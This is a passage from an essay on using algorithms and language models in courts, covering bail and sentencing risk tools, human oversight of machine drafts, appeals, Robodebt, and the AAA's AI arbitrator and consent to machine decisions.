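Commissioners who saw the recommendation did not approve it automatically: they overrode it in about a quarter of cases, and nearly half the time when it was for cash bail. Seeing it led them to agree with it in only about 6 cases out of 100. In another 70, they would have agreed with it anyway.

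It is harder to say whether the overriding helped because, as in the New York bail study, nobody can see what would have happened after the opposite decision. But commissioners got the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings, so both halves should contain about the same share of people who would have missed court. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in mistakes between the halves, and they found no significant difference. Seeing the recommendation didn't make commissioners more accurate, and they weren't reliably right when they overrode it.

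Following the tool every time would probably have been worse, because it would have demanded cash from more people who didn't need that condition. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted an unnecessary demand for cash as anywhere from a hundredth as bad as a wrong release to a hundred times as bad, and found no weight at which the tool alone was clearly better than the commissioners. Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the same facts, though a newer model might do better.

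So the commissioners' freedom to override the tool was useful overall, even though no single override deserved much trust. The unnecessary bail counts against having judges defer to the tool, but the overrides weren't accurate enough to give much confidence that judges will catch its mistakes.

The final results, published in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the recommendations shifted decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond (the signed promise) when the commissioner saw the score and 58 per cent when the commissioner didn't. But 28 per cent of people in one half of the trial went on to new criminal activity and 27 per cent in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial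 fairness didn't change either.

Danser and colleagues have two tentative explanations. First, people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the tool gave commissioners little information. Second, they estimate that cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrested people. If so, even a commissioner who knew exactly when to trust the tool could hardly have improved the results, which limits what we can learn from the trial about human oversight.

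An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the tool made commissioners more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards risky men. The tool doesn't use gender, so if the pattern is real, it came from how commissioners read the scores, and testing the software alone would not have revealed it.

The county didn't wait for these results, except perhaps the earliest. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The final report came out four years later.

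### Virginia judges and the young

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for judges to use when sentencing people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences, hoping to keep the safest quarter of them out of jail or prison. If an offender scored below a cutoff, the judge received a form with the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just below and just above the tool's cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. The two groups were almost identical apart from the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences was probably due to it. Offenders who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges were clearly paying attention to the tool, but fewer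 than half of the people it recommended for an alternative got one.

Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. This was partly because judges were lenient with young offenders. The tool scores young people as risky because they reoffend more, but judges have long thought them less to blame. After courts began using the scores, young offenders' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

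Someone who wants sentences only to prevent crime would see these overrides as errors, while someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves another chance would see them as ordinary mitigation. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated how badly judges predict, because it counted this kind of leniency as a failure of prediction. Their caution also applies to the New York bail study. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they estimate that if judges had strictly followed the tool, fewer people would have been locked up overall, but young people would have received longer sentences.

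Some uses of discretion were less appealing. In the courts that seemed to rely most on the scores, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because judges were more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than toward black defendants with the same scores.

A separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend raising the upper limit of a sentence, yet sentences for rape fell on average after judges started to receive its scores. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that a low score protected judges politically, since a judge could point to it if somebody she had treated leniently committed another crime. If they are right, judges may sometimes follow a machine because they can blame it later, even when they have enough time to check it.

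### Overriding a score and rewriting a draft

The review *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. This should reassure people who think judges simply do what the software recommends. Judges in Virginia even seemed to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what Vos predicts.

But these tools don't test Vos's argument, because they don't save the judge much work. A commissioner who sees a bail score still has to hold the hearing and decide, and disagreeing with the score takes no longer than agreeing. A judge who gets a complete draft decision in the cyclist's case can sign it at once. If she thinks the finding about the lights is wrong, she has to go back to the witness statements and then rewrite the finding, the deduction and the reasons. That extra work matters more when she has a full list of cases.

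No published experiment seems to have given judges drafts from a language model and measured how many mistakes they catch. Even a good experiment might not predict how judges would behave in daily use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats a judge's automation bias as something that can vary with the design of the experiment. In Dane County, for example, commissioners saw the recommendation in only half of their hearings, so they kept practising without it. A commissioner who sees it every day for ten years may rely on it more or learn to ignore it.

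### What courts have allowed

Judges have already ruled on machine advice, and have been fairly permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis received six years in prison after pleading guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge had mentioned his high COMPAS scores. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a score whose method the company kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a score so long as it doesn't determine the sentence, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required a written warning about the tool's limits.

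Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but neither he nor anyone else could check, because he had already seen the score. Most criminal files contain enough bad facts to justify a range of sentences, so a judge who starts from a machine's score can usually find independent reasons afterwards for the sentence it suggests.

China has gone further with advice on sentencing. According to Vos, judges there already use AI routinely in sentencing, although a human stays "in the loop". Prosecutors have software too. A commentary in China Daily describes System 206, which assesses the strength of the evidence and how dangerous a suspect is, and a Shanghai program trained on more than 17,000 cases to choose charges for eight common offences. The commentary argues that AI must remain a tool and that judges must keep ultimate control. But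 if software has helped to choose the charge and then suggests the sentence, the judge may be the first person with both the power and a reason to question it. Without knowing how often Chinese judges depart from the advice, and what happens to those who do, outsiders can't tell whether the judges are a real check on the software.

The Nevada lawsuit over an alleged AI ruling, *Phillips v. Parlade*, shows how little a litigant can do after such a ruling. The man who sued argued that a state judge had handed all of her decision-making to AI, so the ruling wasn't a judicial act and she had lost her immunity. In August 2026 a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected this argument based on the kind of act involved, without deciding whether the allegation was true. Issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge, the dispute was about a case before the state judge, and nobody claimed that she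 had acted outside her chambers, so immunity applied.

Judicial immunity exists so that judges don't have to defend themselves against everyone who loses. It already covers rulings made out of malice, so it would be odd if it didn't cover laziness too. As Volokh pointed out in Reason, the litigant could still raise the complaint on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. But he would need evidence of how the judge reached her ruling, and a signed judgment doesn't show how long she spent on it.

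### Judges who never learned to check

Everything so far assumes that the judge could find the mistakes if she had the time. Lord Sales doubts that this will stay true. Hilborne reported that he told a conference that judges' "critical faculties will atrophy" if they leave research, analysis and writing to machines. Young lawyers, he said, learn by reading 50 cases until they sense which ones matter, and by making bad points and finding out why they are bad. If firms give that work to software, the profession will stop producing people who can check machine judgments, even though courts will insist that a human check every one.

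Vos (2026), in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, agrees that it will be hard to train lawyers in legal analysis when AI does the groundwork, but he is sure the profession will find a way. Sales proposes one way, which is to protect parts of legal education and judicial training in which people have to research, draft and reason without AI. He thinks the result may be a smaller group of lawyers with much more intensive training.

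Sales's warning is an untested prediction, and American judges are a partial counterexample, since many have let law clerks write their first drafts for decades. Those judges, however, usually learned to write legal arguments themselves before anyone drafted for them. The warning is also difficult to test on current judges. A judge who joined the bench in 2020 had decades of practice without language models, so she may check their drafts very well. If a court concluded from her performance that human checking works, it would be relying on a skill that her successor in 2050 may not have. Briggs (2026) urges lawyers to identify, "before it is too late", what the human parts of the process contribute. He seems right, because a court that never recorded how well its judges did unaided can't tell later what it has lost.

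### Ways to keep the check honest

The cleanest remedy is for the judge to decide before she sees the machine's advice, since the advice can't influence a decision she has already written down. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) suggests a compatible approach, in which AI flags decisions that depart from the usual pattern in a way that hints at bias, and the judge reconsiders before she finalises the sentence. The models in that study differed too much from each other, and from one run to the next, for courts to use them yet. A flag could also push judges towards the average, like the warnings that Chinese courts use.

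Deciding first saves no time, however. If each of the 1,000 cases takes two hours to decide, the judge needs 2,000 hours with or without the software. But if she decides only 50 cases, chosen at random, before seeing the machine's proposals, and spends 20 minutes checking each of the other 950, she needs about 417 hours.

It also lets the court compare how often the judge disagrees with the machine when she decides first and when she sees its proposal first. If she disagrees in 8 of the 50 cases she decided first (16 per cent), but changes only 19 of the other 950 proposals (2 per cent), the machine is probably deciding many of the cases she signs. Her rate of agreement alone wouldn't reveal this. In the Dane County trial, the same comparison gave 30.1 and 24.5 per cent, a much smaller gap. The comparison shows whether a judge is still exercising her own judgment, but not whether she or the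 machine was right.

Random audits, in which a second judge redoes a few cases from the original papers, are better for finding real mistakes, but they do little for the individual litigant. If 30 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, an audit of 50 would find one or two of them on average, and about one time in five it would find none. Audits mainly help by making judges expect that their decisions might be checked.

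A court could also test a judge by mixing fictional files into her list, with drafts that misstate a date, leave out a witness or cite a case that doesn't exist, and counting how many of these errors she catches. If she catches 14 out of 20, and is equally good with real drafts, she will miss 9 of the 30 real mistakes. Judges would probably hate the test, and they might learn to look for the kinds of error testers usually plant. It also can't work for discretionary decisions, because nobody can plant a wrong answer to whether the cyclist should lose 15 per cent or 25. But it would cost little, harm no litigant, and show within months whether two minutes is enough.

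The remaining remedy is a duty to give independent reasons, as in *Loomis*. A language model can now write those reasons too, so the duty has to require judges to write them personally. When the duty applies also matters. Virginia judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, and they stayed within the guidelines about 80 per cent of the time. They didn't have to explain rejecting the risk tool's recommendation of an alternative to jail, and they followed that recommendation less than half the time. The two kinds of advice differ in other ways, so the requirement to explain may not be what caused the gap. Still, requiring written reasons only when judges disagree with a machine gives busy judges one more reason to agree with it.

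A better rule would make the judge write something when she agrees with the machine. In the cyclist's case, it could require her to explain in her own words why she rejected the losing side's best point, such as the driver's claim that the lights were off. She couldn't do this well without reading what the witnesses said. It might take half an hour per case, or 500 hours for 1,000 cases.

Some courts won't have those hours. They would do better to admit that the machine is deciding than to pay a judge to sign 1,000 drafts at two minutes each. The parties would then know that a machine had decided their case, and the legal limits on automated decisions would apply without an argument over whether the judge's signature made the decision a human one.

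## Appeal to a human judge as the last safeguard

A court that openly lets a machine decide can still offer the loser a human judge. Many people would find this reassuring, because a mistake that a judge can put right is less frightening than one that nobody can. Of Vos's three reasons for hesitating over machine judges, the one about last resorts makes a human judge essential at the end of a case. It runs as follows:

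1. If a government office or a company decides wrongly about somebody, that person can challenge the decision in court.
2. If the last court to hear a case decides wrongly, nobody can challenge its decision.
3. Therefore a human judge should make that last decision.

In Durham, Vos said that judicial decisions are "the end of the road". In February 2026 he said at the Old Bailey that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions", New Law Journal reported.

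Vos also saw a difficulty, which is that a machine's decision isn't final if the loser can still appeal to a human judge. It then looks more like a pension office's calculation than a court's final ruling. He expects many people to ask why machines shouldn't take the routine decisions and leave the judge as "the decision-maker of last resort". The finality argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the last decision in a case.

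Appeal to a human judge isn't a complete safeguard, since human judges in the last court make mistakes too. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1953 that he and his colleagues were "infallible only because we are final". If the only worry is that some mistakes can't be corrected, the last decision should go to whoever makes the fewest mistakes, which might one day be a machine.

This argument justifies requiring a human only if we add the premise that a person must answer for any order that nobody can correct. That premise is the responsibility argument again, and it is strongest here because only the court that made the final decision can answer for it after the last appeal, whereas at earlier stages a judge can examine the machine's decision on appeal and answer for leaving it in place.

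With that premise the argument is a good one, but although the last decision in law may be the Supreme Court's, most people never appeal, so the first decision they get is also their last. Vos worries that economic pressure could lead machines to make final decisions "by default". This also happens whenever someone loses before a machine and pays without appealing.

### What makes an appeal worth having

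Suppose a machine orders the van driver to pay the cyclist £32,000, although he sent in a photograph that he says shows her lights were off. To appeal, he needs to know why he lost. If the only reason given is that the evidence favours the cyclist, he can't tell whether the software overlooked his photograph or took it to show a different bicycle. Even a clear explanation may not describe what produced the result, so a judge who only checks the explanation for faults could miss the real mistake.

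The scope of the appeal therefore matters. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes two ways to challenge a government decision in Australia. In merits review, a tribunal makes a fresh decision on all the evidence, including evidence the original official never saw. In judicial review, a court usually considers only whether the decision was lawful and, if it wasn't, sends the case back to the original decision-maker. If a court sent the driver's case back to the same software with the same papers, he could expect much the same answer.

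Ordinary English appeals fall somewhere in between. Appeal judges are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, which makes sense when the original judge watched the witnesses give evidence. There is little reason for that reluctance when software decided the case from the papers, because the appeal judge has the same papers and nobody has listened to the driver. If the judge defers to the software, no person will decide whether the lights were on. An appeal from a machine's decision should therefore include a full rehearing of any disputed fact, and European human rights law may require one when the dispute is about somebody's honesty.

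An appeal also has to be affordable. In Australia, according to the Ombudsman, welfare claimants can go to the tribunal for free, while some other applicants pay between A$1,121 and A$3,496. In the UK, the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the tribunal closed about 17,000 immigration and asylum appeals between April and June 2026, 17 per cent of them because nobody had paid the fee. No judge decided those nearly 3,000 appeals, and the unpaid fees are no guide to which of them, if any, were hopeless.

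Immigration and asylum appeals took 65 weeks on average. If a machine decides in minutes but the appeal takes that long, the winner has more than a year to enforce a wrong decision, so the court would have to suspend serious orders until the appeal is decided. Deadlines for appealing should stay long, however. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, said that people take days or months to understand and accept conclusions that AI reaches in seconds. A court that gave losing parties 48 hours to appeal, because everything else had become quicker, would prevent many of them from appealing.

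Good appeals take a lot of judges' time, however. Suppose a human judge needs five hours for each of 10,000 cases, or 50,000 hours in total. If a machine decides them all and one loser in ten gets a full rehearing, the judges need only 5,000 hours. But if appeals are free, quick and start afresh, losers have little reason not to appeal. If six in ten do, the judges need 30,000 hours, and most litigants go through two decisions instead of one. A government that bought the machine to save money will be tempted to make appeals slow or unpleasant. A refundable deposit, with an exemption for people who can't afford it, would be a fairer way to discourage hopeless appeals.

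### Most mistakes stay where they are

Even a good appeal system corrects few mistakes if few people use it. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. One in five of the people it wronged appeals (100 people), and so do 190 people who rightly lost. The human court corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes but wrongly reverses 19 of the 190 correct decisions. The number of wrong decisions falls only from 500 to 439 (500 − 80 + 19).

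The court gave the 100 wronged people who appealed an 80 per cent chance of putting things right, but it did nothing for the 400 who did not appeal. The table shows how much three possible improvements would help if everything else stayed the same.

| Improvement | Appeals heard | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 439 |
| The appeal court makes no mistakes | 290 | 400 |
| Three times as many people appeal, with good cases and bad | 870 | 317 |
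| The machine makes half as many mistakes | 240 | 229 |

A better machine would help most, and perfect appeal judges least. A government that tests its software poorly because it expects appeals to catch the mistakes is therefore relying on the weaker protection.

The example also shows that the success rate of appeals can be misleading. The court allows 99 of the 290 appeals, or 34 per cent. A newspaper might report that the machine gets a third of its cases wrong, when the true figure is 5 per cent. A low success rate could make the machine look more accurate than it is, if people with good cases were too poor, ill or frightened to appeal.

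### Disability benefits in England and Wales

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Personal Independence Payment to people whose illness or disability makes life more expensive. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions from 2021 to 2025. Of these decisions, claimants appealed against 7 per cent and tribunals overturned 3 per cent at a hearing. These results show what happens to appeals in a system that makes millions of decisions, but because officials decide the claims, the figures don't show how often people would appeal against a machine.

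Claimants must ask DWP to reconsider before they can appeal. Out of every 100 completed reconsiderations, 84 left the award unchanged but only 34 led to an appeal. So at least 50 claimants in every 100 got no change and had not appealed by March 2026, though a few may still do so.

Some of those 50 probably had good cases. When tribunals held a hearing, they overturned DWP's decision 65 per cent of the time. DWP's overall error rate may be different, because people who persist through two stages are likely to have stronger cases than those who give up, and the tribunal may hear evidence that the official never had.

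DWP also changed its decision in the claimant's favour in 19 per cent of appeals before a tribunal heard them. The figure was 45 per cent for appeals that followed a review of an existing award. These claimants got a better decision just by lodging an appeal, but they had to know it was worth lodging one after DWP had already refused to change its decision.

Human judges' decisions are sometimes overturned on appeal too. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment judges, dismissed only 47 per cent of the appeals that reached a final hearing in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice. Many weaker appeals never reach a final hearing, so this figure doesn't show how often employment judges are wrong. For the same reason, a court could use overturn rates to compare its machine with its judges only if the same sorts of people appealed in both cases.

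Appeals from a machine court would also join a long queue. Tribunals received 46,000 appeals about benefits and child support between April and June 2026 and closed 31,000. An appeal took 37 weeks on average, and 129,000 were waiting at the end of June, 63 per cent more than a year earlier.

### Robodebt

An appeal can fully succeed for one person without changing anything for anyone else. In 2015 the Australian government began a largely automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how the scheme took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year.

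A hypothetical case shows why this went wrong. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The program averages her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it counts her as earning A$500 a fortnight while she was on benefits, although she truthfully reported earning nothing. If a recipient couldn't explain such a difference to the department's satisfaction, the department demanded repayment and usually added a 10 per cent "recovery fee". In most cases no official looked at the file.

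The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. In 2016, people who challenged their debts began to win. Between then and 2022, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal refused to rely on averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. But the hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn about them.

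Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, asked the department to answer several legal questions and invited it to a hearing. The department sent written arguments that didn't address two of the questions, and it sent nobody to the hearing. In March 2017 he ruled that averaging a person's income couldn't prove a debt. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for challenging the ruling, but the department kept using averaging for other people and didn't tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases.

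The department never challenged any of the 431 decisions before the tribunal's higher tier, which usually published its rulings. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department had less to lose by accepting the decisions than by risking a public defeat. An insurance company could do the same in a machine court. If the software regularly undervalued back injuries, the company could pay the few claimants who appealed and keep what it saved on all the others.

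At the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, lawyers asked the manager of the department's appeals branch about a tribunal ruling she had not read. She replied that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). This would be a weaker excuse today, because software could now sort through that many decisions quickly.

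The government ended the scheme in June 2020. By then, The New Daily reported, it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people had taken their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts. The tribunal's 431 decisions amounted to about one for every 880 of those people. In a 2021 judgment, the Federal Court said the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's rulings or appealing against them to a court.

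The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. A new tribunal must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and its president must tell ministers about recurring problems. The tribunal can also make a department attend a hearing, and a senior panel can rehear an important case from the beginning. Kyrou was confident that these and other reforms would together prevent another Robodebt, though he accepted that a department might avoid a ruling from the panel by offering to settle.

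There is already some reason for doubt. In August 2024 the old tribunal questioned a different method of calculating welfare debts. Two months later, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the social services department announced that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's. This time the dispute was public, but the people affected still couldn't rely on the tribunal's ruling.

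Robodebt shows that when an appeal succeeds, a machine court should find the cause of the mistake and correct the other cases it affected. Robodebt was a crude formula run by a government department, and a court would presumably take its own appeal judges more seriously, but the lesson still applies. Suppose 200 of the 500 mistakes in the earlier example have the same cause, such as software that misreads dates written in the American style, and appeals correct 32 of them. If the court uses those appeals to find the cause, then reopens and corrects the other 168 cases, the number of wrong decisions falls from 439 to 271 without any more appeals, which is a bigger improvement than getting three times as many people to appeal.

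A court couldn't easily do this with a hundred human judges, whose mistakes have many different causes. But somebody must have a duty to look for the shared cause, and it shouldn't be a ministry that would have to pay for the corrections.

### Where new law comes from

In Durham, Vos warned that the development of the law might be "stultified" if machines took all the decisions, and in April 2026 said that humans would remain crucial to developing legal principles as society adapts to machines. In a common-law country, a judge may notice that an old rule gives an absurd result in a new situation and explain why, and a higher court may then change the rule. If a machine treated the new situation as an ordinary case under the old rule and the loser did not appeal, the higher court would never hear about the problem.

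One could argue that appeals to human judges are enough. Higher courts already make most new law, and a county court's decision in England doesn't bind any other court. If machines took over the county courts but human judges still heard the appeals, the law would lose no binding precedents.

A Scottish case supports both sides. In 1928 May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that, she said, had a dead snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, and in 1929 Scottish judges rejected similar claims about mice in ginger beer bottles. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the people who consume their products. Much of modern negligence law, including the rules governing the cyclist's claim, developed from that decision.

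The Lords ruled before any court had established whether there was a snail, so they didn't need a trial judge to find the facts. But they could rule only because Donoghue appealed after losing in the court below, and they let her sue as a pauper, without putting up money for the other side's costs. If hardly anyone appeals, a court that relies on appeals to improve the law will have to wait for someone as determined as she was.

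Appeals are probably enough if the court also sends some ordinary cases straight to human judges. It could choose one in fifty at random, which would also help judges keep up their skills. It could let senior judges pick out important cases at the start, as the president of Australia's new tribunal can. Vos asked what should happen when two machines reach opposite answers. A sensible response would be to give the case to a judge, since the disagreement may reveal a gap in the law. The court would still need the random cases, because different models often give the same answer to questions that divide judges.

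### When the machine checks the judge

A court could also reverse the order by having a human judge decide every case and software check each judgment before it took effect. The software would refer suspected mistakes to another judge, so litigants' protection would not depend on having the confidence to appeal.

Suppose judges decide 10,000 cases and get 500 wrong. The software flags 300 of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, 380 of the right ones. The judges who review the flagged decisions are as accurate as the appeal court in the earlier example, so they correct 240 mistakes and wrongly change 38 correct decisions. That leaves 298 wrong decisions, compared with 439 after ordinary appeals.

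This arrangement requires judges to decide all 10,000 cases and then look again at 680 of them, so it does not help a builder who has waited two years for a hearing. It suits serious cases that would go to a human judge anyway, such as asylum appeals and prison sentences.

Software would be most useful for catching mistakes that another judge can confirm quickly, such as a wrong sum, a binding precedent the judge missed, or a witness the judge never mentions in the judgment. It could have caught the mistakes judges made about Wyoming's clear rule in the car-crash experiment. The software would do harm if it flagged decisions merely for being unusual, because the bookkeeper's suspended sentence and Denning's dissent would both look like errors. It should therefore have to identify a particular mistake, not just report that most judges would have decided differently.

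It should also have no power to change a judgment itself, because that would let the machine make the final decision, contrary to the finality argument.

In criminal cases, a court could use the software's check only in the defendant's favour. A convicted prisoner may no longer have a lawyer, so the software could alert the appeal court to an overlooked alibi witness without the prisoner having to find the mistake. Prosecutors in England can rarely appeal against an acquittal, and a program that reads every judgment shouldn't give them a way around that rule.

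## Letting the defendant or the parties choose

A legislature could let the parties choose between a human judge and a machine. This is easier to defend in civil cases than in criminal ones. Two companies that disagree about an invoice can settle it however they like, even by tossing a coin, and hardly anyone else has reason to complain. A burglar's sentence also concerns the people he stole from and everybody who expects courts to punish burglary, so his agreement may not be enough to justify using a machine.

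### An arbitrator that writes the first draft

In arbitration, two sides agree to have somebody other than a court decide their dispute, and courts then enforce the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has run such cases since 1926, opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, a month earlier than Vos dated it. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system handles construction disputes between two parties who argue on documents alone, and its developers trained it on the AAA's past construction awards.

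Suppose a roofer says that a builder owes him $20,000. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the case would go like this:

1. The roofer files his claim online and pays $2,500. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If she refuses, the roofer gets his money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it.
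2. The two sides send in their arguments and documents in turn, with ten business days for each round.
3. The software summarises what they sent, and both sides can comment on the summaries.
4. The software picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. Either side can object and get a different one.
5. The software drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it.

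Afterwards the loser can ask the arbitrator to correct a typing or arithmetic mistake, but not to think again.

The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, says that a human always decides the outcome. Under the rules, though, the parties consent to have the software make "a preliminary decision". In practice, a person signs a draft written by the machine, and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out that the AAA has published no firm guidance on how closely that person must check it. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, it would pay for about six hours of checking if the AAA kept nothing for itself, which may be plenty for a small dispute about a roof.

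Letting the parties comment on the summaries protects them, since the roofer will notice if the software has left out his best photograph. But neither side sees the draft award or the analysis behind it, so they can't point out a bad argument before the arbitrator signs.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that the process is 20 to 25 per cent faster than its ordinary documents-only arbitration and at least 35 per cent cheaper. It gave the same figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), so they can't have come from real disputes. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported a bigger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45. Yet the deadlines in the rules add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, even without the time for comments on the summaries. The parties would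 have to file well before their deadlines to finish in 45 calendar days.

According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A roofer who is owed $20,000 wants his money quickly, but the builder who owes it benefits from every month of delay and can refuse.

The two sides could agree to a machine decision in their original contract, before either knows which of them will want to delay. More cases would then go to the machine, but signing a long building contract that contains such a clause is weaker evidence that someone wanted a machine to judge him than agreeing after the dispute has begun.

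### Trying the machine first

The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to give one party a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might decide. It is meant for planning and settlement, and Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) suggests using it for a trial run of a case. A party could also use it to decide whether to consent.

Suppose both sides expect a human arbitrator to award about $20,000, and the roofer runs his papers through the simulator. If the simulated award is $15,000, he refuses the AI arbitrator. If it is $25,000, he proposes the AI arbitrator to the builder as a cheap and modern way to settle the dispute, and she may well agree if she hasn't run the same test. Over many disputes, the side that tests first will use the AI arbitrator mostly when it expects a better result from it. The forecast is rough, because the simulator has only one side's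 papers, but an insurance company that has been through hundreds of real cases would hardly need it. A claimant with one injury in her life would have to choose without knowing the likely result, against an opponent who does.

### What counts as consent

Vos said in Sydney that nobody should have to accept a machine's decision without "freely and fully informed consent". He sees no objection in principle to "competent commercial parties" agreeing to a process like the AAA's. He doesn't say what a person would need to know to be fully informed, or how free the choice has to be.

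The European Court of Human Rights has partly answered when such a choice is valid, in cases about waiving the right to a fair hearing under article 6. The waiver must be unequivocal, have safeguards in proportion to what the person is giving up, and not run against an important public interest. The person must also be able to foresee its consequences. Data protection law similarly allows a fully automated decision if the person explicitly consents.

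The court doesn't always accept a defendant's agreement to give up a trial. In *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), officials accused a butcher of overcharging for meat and ordered his shop to close until his trial unless he paid 10,000 francs to settle. He paid, but the court held that he hadn't freely given up his right to a trial, because weeks or months without a shop would have cost him far more.

In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had accepted rules that sent her doping case to private arbitration. Her only alternative was to give up professional skating, so the court treated the arbitration as compulsory and required it to meet the standards of article 6.

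Pechstein's case could matter a great deal for machine decisions. Bloomberg Government reported that the AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes. A warehouse worker who has to accept an AI arbitrator to get a job is closer to Pechstein than to a construction company with its own lawyers. English law already limits this kind of consent, since an arbitration clause in a consumer contract doesn't bind the consumer in claims of up to £5,000. Parliament could apply the same rule to machine decisions, so that a consumer could agree to one only after the dispute had begun.

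To count as "fully informed", the cyclist should know how often the machine gets such claims wrong, how its awards compare with those of judges, how long she would wait for a judge, and whether she could appeal to one. Courts don't have most of this information yet. Vos says that in most countries nobody has built or tested the models that courts would need, so even a willing litigant couldn't yet make a fully informed choice.

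From January 2027, an arbitrator in California "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, as Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports. If the ban applies even when both parties want AI to decide, it is stricter than Vos's rule. A court in Quebec has already annulled an award because an arbitrator improperly left the decision to AI. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that the California law leaves the line between help and delegation unclear, and an arbitrator who signs an AI's draft unchanged would be near that line.

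David Horton, an American law professor, told Bloomberg Government that federal arbitration law might override a complete state ban. Amy Schmitz, another American law professor, doubted that federal law would enforce an award that no human had approved, even if the parties had requested such an award. Two companies in America therefore can't be sure that a court would uphold their agreement to a purely machine-made award.

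### Rights that run one way

Criminal courts already give defendants some choice over who decides their case, but that choice has limits. Mortimer Singer, on trial for defrauding amateur songwriters, asked for a judge to try him without a jury. The judge was willing, but the prosecutors refused, and a jury convicted him. In *Singer v. United States* (1965), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that being able to give up a right does not give a defendant a right to its opposite, and that Singer had received the impartial jury trial the Constitution promised him.

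The court accepted that the government has a legitimate interest in who tries a case. It left open whether a defendant's reasons for wanting a judge could be so strong that a jury trial would be unfair, but Singer's wish to shorten the trial wasn't enough.

Under English law, a defendant accused of an offence of middling seriousness, such as theft, has also been able to insist on a jury trial in the Crown Court, even when the magistrates were willing to hear the case. But a defendant cannot insist on being tried by magistrates who think the case is too serious for them.

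By analogy, a defendant could insist on a human judge but not on a machine. A legislature could still let him choose a machine, with or without requiring the prosecution or the court to agree. Neither example proves that this arrangement is right. The law prefers juries for historical reasons, and a country that came to think machines were fairer might reverse the preference.

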